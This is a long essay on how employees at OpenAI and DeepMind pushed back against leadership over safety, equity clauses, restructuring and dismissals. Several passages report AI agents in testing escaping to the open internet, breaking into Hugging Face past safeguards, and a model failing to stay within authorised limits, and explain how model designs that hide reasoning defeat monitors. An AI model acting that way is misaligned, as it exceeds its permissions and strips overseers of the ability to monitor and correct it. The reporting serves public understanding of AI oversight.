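The staff eventually got some of what they wanted, but their warnings may not have been the reason. Sottiaux moved the engineers a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That July, outside researchers also used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reach the shared repository.

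In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool for staff to identify executives likely to meet Saudi ministers. Restricting access to code would not have kept a recording device out of the room, but tighter limits on internal documents might have made the search harder.

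### Why did OpenAI dismiss Leopold Aschenbrenner?

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, the safety researcher who refused to sign the letter supporting Altman, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He argued that the company was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets, and later sent the memo to some of the directors.

A hacker had already got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early that year and taken details of its technology. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* (2024) says executives told staff and the board about the breach, but not the public or the FBI. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

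In response to the memo, the directors "hassled leadership about security", according to Aschenbrenner, whom NDTV quotes. He said executives were unhappy that he had gone to the board. The human resources department also gave him a formal warning, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. In the first report, Woo and Palazzolo of The Information wrote that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a document he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, which he describes as common practice at OpenAI. He denies that it contained sensitive information. He also says the company told him explicitly that the security memo was "a major reason" for his dismissal.

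OpenAI denies this. Its spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, said the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI had dealt with the hack and told the board about it before he joined.

Aschenbrenner's account is detailed but, as thezvi notes, it gives only one side. OpenAI has not published the document he shared or its record of the dismissal, so outsiders cannot judge how sensitive the document was. Bourgeois's quoted statement also does not explain why Aschenbrenner received the earlier warning. The memo and the sharing may both have contributed to the dismissal, since managers who were already angry about the memo may have been less willing to forgive the sharing.

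California's SB 53 might have made retaliation easier for him to prove if it had been in force and had covered his job and his memo. But it would not have protected his conversation with the three researchers.

### The promise of computing power

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it promised to give the team, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured so far. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received it, citing people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the chips used to train and run models, according to Quartz.

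One difficulty was that OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20 percent. Suppose it had secured 100,000 chips. If the team was to have a fifth of them every year, it should have had 20,000 from the start. If the 20 percent was a total to be spread evenly over the four years, it should have had 5,000 a year. OpenAI could even have allotted it 1,000 a year for three years and 17,000 in the last:

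1,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 + 17,000 = 20,000

The New Yorker later found that the team had received only 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. The last reading of the promise, under which OpenAI was still on schedule, is hard to defend because the team needed computing power to run its experiments and lasted less than a year.

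Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time. Sutskever instead said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, so his resignation is much weaker evidence of a dispute over safety.

Leike's dispute was with executives, and there is no public sign that he appealed to the board. Within days of his resignation, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups (Goldman and Kahn 2024), so leaving did not get the team its chips. More safety researchers left over the summer. Fortune (2024) names eight people who had gone by late August, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Their departures left fewer people to argue for safety inside the company, which is how Hirschman had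 warned that exit could weaken voice.

Later in May, OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) points out that Altman was one of its members, although Leike had just criticised the company's leadership. At first the committee could only make recommendations. The timing suggests that the resignations hastened its creation, but OpenAI had also just begun training its next major model, which gave it another reason to review its safeguards.

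Leike had wanted computing power for research, and a committee that reviews safety decisions does not replace that. But the committee lasted, became independent of Altman that September, and now has some power over releases. If the resignations helped create it, they achieved more than the team's requests for computing power had.

### How did OpenAI tie vested equity to silence?

Employees who leave an AI company expect to lose their unvested equity. Until May 2024, those who left OpenAI could also lose their vested equity if they refused to promise never to criticise the company.

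OpenAI gave departing employees a letter saying they had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. The release came with an agreement not to disparage the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox, whose report Willison quotes, found that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested units.

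The engineer with 4,800 units who resigns after eighteen months forfeits the 3,000 that haven't vested. If she then refuses to sign, she could also lose the 1,800 she has earned. She might give those up to warn the public about one dangerous product, but few people would do so just to keep the right to complain someday.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety and governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said publicly that he had given up his equity to do so. Piper published her first report in May. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the clause and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces.

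Piper then published documents that cast doubt on this. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, had signed a letter with the 60-day deadline. Business Insider reports that in April 2023 Altman had signed papers that set up the holding company for employees' equity and gave it almost unlimited power over their units. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* says the documents suggest that Altman did know. His signature shows that he had the chance to find out, though it does not prove that he had read the papers closely.

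OpenAI gave in within a week of the first report. It promised not to cancel vested equity, removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from the ban unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. Former employees still could not disclose confidential information, which was one of the complaints in the open letter they helped write the following month.

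This was the clearest victory for OpenAI's former staff in these years, and they won it through the press without involving the board. They had advantages that Leike lacked. Everyone at OpenAI with equity had a reason to want the clause gone, including people who never thought about AI risk. The company could drop it without giving up chips or delaying a launch. The threat was also hard to defend in public. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called it "egregious and unusual".

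### Going over the board's head

Former employees could now criticise OpenAI without risking their equity, and in April 2025 some of them tried to stop its reorganisation. Since 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit had controlled a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. If the cap was 100 times the investment, someone who had invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that.

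OpenAI said in December 2024 that it wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and fund charitable work in fields such as health care and education, but would no longer control the company.

The former employees had no vote on the plan, and the directors they might have appealed to were proposing it. But OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and holds charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could go to court to protect its purpose. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

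Twelve former employees first asked the federal court hearing Musk v. Altman, on 11 April 2025, for permission to file a brief supporting Musk's argument that OpenAI was abandoning its mission. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees", according to Fortune (2025), and his objections included the exit agreements. The judge rejected the brief because it made factual claims and did not help her decide the legal questions.

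A second group wrote to the attorneys general on 17 April. Law professors, AI researchers, three Nobel laureates and ten former OpenAI employees signed the letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025). Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counts nine former employees, apparently leaving out Page Hedley, who helped organise the campaign and had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. NBC DFW reports that the board received its copy five days after the letter's date, so the letter was not really an appeal to the directors.

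The signatories argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. They asked the attorneys general to stop the plan, to put 13 questions to OpenAI, to preserve six safeguards and to make the board more independent.

OpenAI answered that the plan would strengthen its nonprofit. It compared the new company to Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The organisers replied that none of the former OpenAI staff who had signed the letter worked at Anthropic. Markov worked there, but he had joined only the court brief.

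On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The campaigners thought this "might be a step in the right direction", but had two major objections. The new company, unlike the existing one, would not have to put its mission above investors' interests, and the nonprofit would lose its direct power over daily operations, including the power to fire executives (Tong, 2025, *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan*).

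OpenAI defended the revised plan in a 13-page letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's control, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Luigi Zingales, an economist who had signed the April letter, responded to this kind of argument by saying that capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise money.

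### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the reorganisation. In return, OpenAI accepted conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a signed memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The table compares these conditions with what the former employees and their allies had asked for in April.

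| What the April letter asked for | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps control | It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them |
| The mission comes before profit | Only in decisions about safety and security |
| Attorneys general, directors and others with a special interest can enforce the mission | California can take disputes over the memorandum to court; no new right for others |
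| Investors' profits stay capped | No caps; the nonprofit gets about 26 percent of the company, and more shares if its value grows more than tenfold |
| OpenAI would still stop competing and help a safer project that was close to advanced AI | The company publishes and uses the charter that contains this promise |
| The nonprofit owns any artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Access to the company's models and research, but no ownership |
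| Most directors have no financial interest in the company | Most of the company's directors are independent, as judged by its own board |
| The board has its own staff and budget | Reasonable help from the company's staff, free of charge |
| Removal of any director who undermined the integrity of the decision to restructure | Nothing |

The new rule on safety and security matters most to employees. If OpenAI's directors had to decide what to do about our engineer's weak monitor, they could not consider the revenue lost by delaying the launch. The rule would still let them argue that a delay would harm the mission, perhaps because a less careful rival would get ahead. The April signatories had expected this argument and thought OpenAI's record made it unconvincing.

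OpenAI also confirmed that the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee already had this power, so the condition mainly makes it harder to take away. In California's memorandum, OpenAI promised the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, which sounds stronger than the power to object in its published rules. OpenAI must send the attorney general the contract containing that right but does not have to publish it.

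The nonprofit's control of the company is less secure than it looks. Its board can give up the special shares that let it appoint the company's directors, although it must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to do so. In October 2025, all the nonprofit's directors except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company.

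Delaware tried to reduce this overlap by requiring that, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 appears to meet this requirement, since he votes on the nonprofit's board and is only an observer on the company's. Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, may owe his seat partly to Delaware's conditions, though nobody has shown that he was appointed because of them.

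Losing the profit caps could cost the nonprofit an enormous amount, but only if OpenAI becomes far more valuable than any company has ever been. *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* works through a case in which it is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, nearly all of that would have gone to the nonprofit. A 26 percent stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before counting any extra shares or the effect of later share sales:

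0.26 × $30.9 trillion = $8.03 trillion

If OpenAI does only moderately well, the nonprofit may be better off with the shares, because investors would never have reached the caps. Altman defended the change by saying the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not now that there were many companies.

The Not For Private Gain campaigners called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission, in their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Markov said it was better than he had expected. He thought the overlap between the boards mattered somewhat less because the nonprofit's directors still had a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general could enforce.

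### Who changed OpenAI's plan?

The attorneys general probably had the most influence, because they could take OpenAI to court. Jennings opened her review in October 2024, six months before the former employees wrote to her. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half. Both had an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, acknowledged changing the plan in discussions with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

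OpenAI also had to finish reorganising by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank, so the delay from even a lawsuit it expected to win could have been very expensive. In September, the attorneys general added to the pressure with an angry letter to the board about deaths linked to ChatGPT.

Other campaigners started before the former employees. Public Citizen first wrote to officials about OpenAI's nonprofit in January 2024. A coalition of Californian charities, foundations and labour groups appealed to Bonta two weeks before the April letter became public, but it focused on getting the nonprofit a fair price. The former employees and their allies insisted that the nonprofit keep control, which is closer to what OpenAI conceded in May.

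Musk's lawsuit also threatened the plan, and it gave the campaigners evidence. They quoted a 2015 email from his court filings in which Altman had proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world. But Musk had not stopped the reorganisation by the time the attorneys general approved it. At the trial the following spring, he asked the court to undo it and remove Altman and Brockman (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026). He lost and said he would appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026).

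It is hard to tell how much the former employees contributed. OpenAI changed its plan 18 days after the date of their letter, but it had already been talking to the attorneys general for months. The best evidence for their influence is the rule on safety and security decisions. In May they complained that the new company would not have to put its mission above investors' interests, and by October its directors had to do so when making those decisions. Jennings says this had been one of her aims from the beginning, so she might have insisted on it without them.

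## What happened to employees who objected at OpenAI in 2026?

Three disputes inside OpenAI became public in 2026. Executives turned down two employees who wanted closer monitoring of new models during testing, and OpenAI's models later broke into Hugging Face. After staff objected to political donations by Greg Brockman, the company's president, OpenAI issued a public statement and Brockman told staff he had no plans to give more. Three safety researchers who wanted limits on hard-to-monitor models lost their jobs.

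All three disputes were with executives. Only the researchers are known to have taken their argument to a director, and there is no public sign that the board voted on any of the three.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

At the end of September 2026, The New York Times revealed that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the July breach to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing what they could do. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no new protections. DT Next reproduces the report under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

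The Times's reporters saw the messages, so the exchange almost certainly took place. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is based on the employees' accounts. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for safety issues, but the remarks the Times quotes do not address the emails.

There is no public evidence that anyone told the board. The Times mentions only unnamed executives as recipients. Employees told the paper that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

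The two employees might have done better to use the internal reporting channel that California's SB 53 requires, if the law covered their jobs and their concern. The channel has a quarterly deadline, so a report they filed in March would have reached the directors by the end of June, before the attack.

OpenAI had other warnings. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, describe the report on the breach that the company published in August. By 26 May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, models in testing had used a software flaw to reach the open internet, and an internal team had noticed. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

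The breach suggests the two employees were right to worry. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running without the automatic systems that review and block risky actions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. The agents did much of their work within 13 hours, so a warning that early would have left plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the replay, and a new attack would be harder to spot. A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. In May, a team noticed that models had got out, but the attack still happened.

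Outsiders who reported security flaws also met resistance at first. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Hacktron could demonstrate a break-in, which was better proof than the two employees' warning that something might go wrong. Acting on the employees' warning might also have delayed a release.

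Members of Congress seem to have learned of the warnings from the press. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, had asked OpenAI about the breach. According to Constantin, OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the two employees. In a follow-up letter that his office published, Casar complained that OpenAI had mostly pointed him to a conference talk, a blog post and reports that were already public.

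### Did staff objections stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Times attributed the decision to "security concerns raised by its researchers".

It is less clear whether the researchers had to fight for the decision. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This sounds more like testers reporting a bad result to executives who agreed than staff overcoming reluctant managers. No researcher has publicly described an argument over the release, and there is no public sign that the Safety and Security Committee ordered the decision.

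The executives had other reasons to hold the model back. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its latest model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet. When staff reviewed older records, they found more unnoticed cases. The company had already paused training of its most advanced models, and after the Hugging Face incident it would have struggled to defend releasing another model with the same fault.

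Before the breach, executives had put the release schedule ahead of a warning about monitoring. In September they gave up a release over security. The most likely explanation is that they had now experienced what had previously only been predicted, though the researchers may also have had stronger evidence about GPT-6.1 than their colleagues had about the earlier models.

### Greg Brockman's political donations

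The argument over Brockman's donations was a dispute with an executive about politics rather than a safety decision, and there is no report that anyone took it to the board. It is still a useful test of how much influence staff have when they ask for something that would not delay a product.

Leading the Future is a super PAC that supports candidates for Congress who favour the AI industry. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. In 2025, Leading the Future and an affiliate, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave the super PAC $25 million that year, and that the group said the couple would give another $25 million in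 2026.

Brockman said he had made the donation in a personal capacity, but some OpenAI employees saw it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. At a meeting in May 2026, they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain how OpenAI was connected to the group. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* calls the meeting tense, based on an employee's account.

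OpenAI responded on 1 June with a statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview first. In the statement, OpenAI wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC, that it did not direct Leading the Future's activities, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Some staff were pleased. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said they could now show the statement to people who work for members of Congress.

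Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become a distraction, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly, and the Times did not report it until 30 September.

The employees probably influenced Brockman, but he also had reasons of his own. The best evidence that their complaints mattered is his message, which mentioned the effect on people at OpenAI. However, Leading the Future had expected his second donation by the end of March, so he had already missed that date when staff confronted Lehane in May. In an interview that month, he also said he did not agree with all of the group's spending. Staff may have been complaining before March, so the missed payment does not rule out their influence. Perhaps he was already hesitating, and their anger made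 it harder for him to go ahead.

The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. It had an interest in saying so, since a group of OpenAI employees had announced in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for it. That sum is less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans had already given to the other side:

$200,000 ÷ $25,000,000 = 0.8%

The June statement also did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, or that Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. Leamer later told Transformer that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that OpenAI gave either group any money. Leamer may have been counting the Brockmans' personal donation as OpenAI's, a connection that OpenAI had told its staff did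 not exist.

Employees may also have had some effect on OpenAI's lobbying. They objected to its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, the company dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Transformer reports this sequence but does not show that the employees caused the change.

These concessions were easy to make because OpenAI did not have to delay a model or reveal a secret, and Brockman could act without asking the board. He also kept $25 million, which Leading the Future could manage without because it had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

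### Designs that hide a model's reasoning

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang asked AI companies to avoid designs that make models' reasoning harder to read, even if those designs would make the models more capable.

Suppose a model in testing finds a stolen password and writes in its reasoning that it will use the password to get into another company's server. A monitor that reads the reasoning can raise an alarm before the model acts. If a new design lets the model work this out without writing anything down, the monitor can see only the login, which may look harmless or be detected too late to stop.

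The researchers had worked on this problem before joining OpenAI. In 2025, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on reading models' reasoning, with Wang and researchers from several rival companies as co-authors. At OpenAI, Korbak looked for the cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra-generation models. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, written arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

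In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Hindustan Times. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a senior executive and the board member. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

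Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni was working "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (the top executives) and believed that senior people supported him. Neither account names the directors or describes their response. As far as is known, this was an informal conversation, not a request for a board decision.

Pachocki also said publicly that he wanted to prevent a race towards designs that nobody can monitor. But if OpenAI alone gave up a design that made its models more capable, a less careful rival could use it and overtake OpenAI. An agreement among the companies would solve that problem, but they can't agree to avoid a design without describing it to each other at least in outline. OpenAI regards its designs as some of its most valuable secrets, so anyone working on such an agreement had to discuss them with outsiders and could leak one through a careless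 sentence.

### The leak inquiry

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Eight days later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI whether it had assessed how changes such as "opaque recurrence" would affect oversight of its models. Recurrence means a model feeds the results of its internal calculations back into itself, so it can do more work before writing anything. The senator also asked why OpenAI had released a model that it had acknowledged would be harder to monitor.

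Within weeks of the article, OpenAI announced internally that it was looking for the source. Its security investigators called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some other employees, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear.

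Besides campaigning from outside OpenAI, Greenblatt was by then a METR contractor, hired to help read the records of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had made Korbak its technical contact for METR's investigation. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on Signal and on OpenAI's Slack. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

If nobody kept copies of the disappearing messages, neither OpenAI nor the researchers have the best evidence of whether the researchers gave away a secret.

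A week after the phone inspections, the company called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. The news came out on 1 October, and Casar promised that day to demand answers from OpenAI. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* takes its title from his reaction.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes posts in which each researcher describes a different explanation from the company. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email.

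OpenAI gave its fullest answer in a post on 9 October, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. The table compares the two sides' claims.

| Disputed point | The researchers' version | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI dismissed them | Balesni says they put safety above the company's near-term interests | They broke clear rules on sensitive information, more than once, and OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns |
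| Whether they revealed secrets | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside | They mishandled sensitive information, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator |
| The Signal chats | Their work required close contact with outsiders, and disappearing messages are normal security practice | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| Wang's access to the email | She had it for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes | OpenAI had no problem with the access itself |
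| What the company told them | Nothing in writing, and no details of what they had mishandled | The breach of trust went beyond what their letter describes, and OpenAI keeps most employment matters private |

Wang's and OpenAI's accounts of her case are the hardest to reconcile. She says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing the email, but the company says the access was not a problem. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with what she read, though she says she shared the contents with nobody.

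Korbak and colleagues write that people were also accusing them of sharing a memo meant for the board. They say that the company never raised this rumour with them and that they believe it is based on a mistake. OpenAI has not said whether the memo was part of the breach of trust.

### Was the reason a pretext?

The researchers think OpenAI used the leak inquiry as an excuse to get rid of them. All three had been outspoken, and thezvi collects some of their posts, including one in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 percent. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin finds it suspicious that OpenAI dismissed them at the same hour for different and apparently weak reasons, and only later mentioned a larger breach of trust.

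OpenAI's record adds to the suspicion that it retaliates against employees who object. A safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT lost her job in January 2026. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Leopold Aschenbrenner had earlier lost his job over information he shared with outside researchers, after he had taken a security warning to the board.

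However, OpenAI's account is plausible. Somebody may well have leaked the information about Astra, and a company would normally investigate a leak whatever it thought of its safety staff. The three could also each have broken a different rule, and meeting them all at the same time would have stopped one from warning the others.

OpenAI had tolerated a lot of criticism. Korbak once posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and that he was very happy he was allowed to say so. At least 394 OpenAI employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which called for slower AI development. If the company had wanted to punish everyone who thought it was moving too fast, it could have punished many more people. This doesn't show that it treated its most active critics fairly, because managers can tolerate employees who sign a letter and still resent someone who organises.

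OpenAI may be staying silent to protect the researchers' privacy or its own legal position. It may also want to avoid a repeat of Aschenbrenner's case. He says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and thezvi thinks this made the company look worse.

The public evidence is not enough to establish why OpenAI dismissed the three. Their case that it applied the rule selectively would be much stronger if OpenAI had warned other employees who used Signal with outside researchers, or ignored the practice, and weaker if it had dismissed them too. Korbak and colleagues believe they acted within the norms of the time and write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time", so the rule may have been unclear.

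### What did the researchers' letter achieve?

The researchers posted their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies on Thursday 8 October. They asked the company to let in outside assessors as Altman had promised, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to share the letter widely inside the company, but did not ask for their jobs back. The letter ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan employees had posted in support of Altman in November 2023.

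OpenAI's research leaders responded quickly. One of them had already told staff on Wednesday that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. In Friday's post, the research leaders said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors and would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They did not promise to avoid any particular design, and said that preserving monitorability required a commitment from the whole industry. The Safety and Security Committee, to which the researchers had written, does not appear to have replied publicly.

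OpenAI agreed with the letter, but as thezvi points out, it would have expressed support for the recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. He suggests judging the company by whether it publishes clear rules for working with outsiders, so its remaining researchers would know what they can safely do.

Wang thought those researchers had already learned a lesson from the dismissals. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that she urged them to "take a stand now" and warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Nothing like the petition for Altman is known to have followed. This time, the dismissed researchers' colleagues had no outside offer to protect them, and most could not know whether OpenAI's accusations were true. Writing about the dismissals, thezvi found that current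 staff were not commenting at all, perhaps because they were afraid or because they believed the company.

Constantin reports that on 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information, and to continue its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

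No public answer is known. The Democrats were in the minority when they wrote, so they could not force OpenAI to reply. On 3 January 2027, their new majorities gain the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents (Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A committee could then demand the findings of the leak inquiry, but none is known to have announced plans to do so.

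It is also unclear whether any of the three has brought a legal claim. California law probably would not protect them for what they told METR or Greenblatt. Balesni might have a better argument about his conversations with executives and a director, if he had warned them of a danger that SB 53 covers.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. This met part of the researchers' first request. Altman had promised access like that of employees, but thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors cannot use the company's Slack and can talk only to some of its staff. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run and is narrower than what METR had proposed.

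All three researchers objected that these terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide problems. Balesni recalled that in the week he lost his job, outside assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access. He had asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's promise.

The terms for Apollo, which Balesni helped to found, may matter most to an employee who still wants to tell an outsider about a weak monitor. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An engineer would therefore do best to tell Apollo how to repeat her tests, so that it could publish its own results.

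## What can employees do when a larger company owns the laboratory?

An engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks a safety monitor is too weak has no laboratory board to write to. Executives at Google decide what DeepMind releases, and the directors above them oversee all of Alphabet, which has about 190,000 employees and earns most of its money from advertising. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to put somebody other than Google in charge of their most powerful systems, but they failed. Staff have since tried petitions, resignations and a union.

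The staff have mostly argued with Google's management, rather than with the owner as the founders did. No staff campaign is known to have led to a vote by Alphabet's board.

### The ethics board promised in 2014

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As part of the sale, the founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, demanded that no military use DeepMind's technology and that an ethics board oversee it.

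According to 9to5Google, The Economist's magazine 1843 later reported some terms of the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which Google and DeepMind had signed. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. It also gave the ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. The companies did not say who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to be members.

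This promised much more than the power to delay a launch, which OpenAI later gave its safety committee. But the board's control would begin only once artificial general intelligence existed, and people disagree about what would count. The promise may also have been hard to enforce. Unless the founders had signed the contract in their own names, DeepMind would have had to sue Google, which now owned it and could replace its directors.

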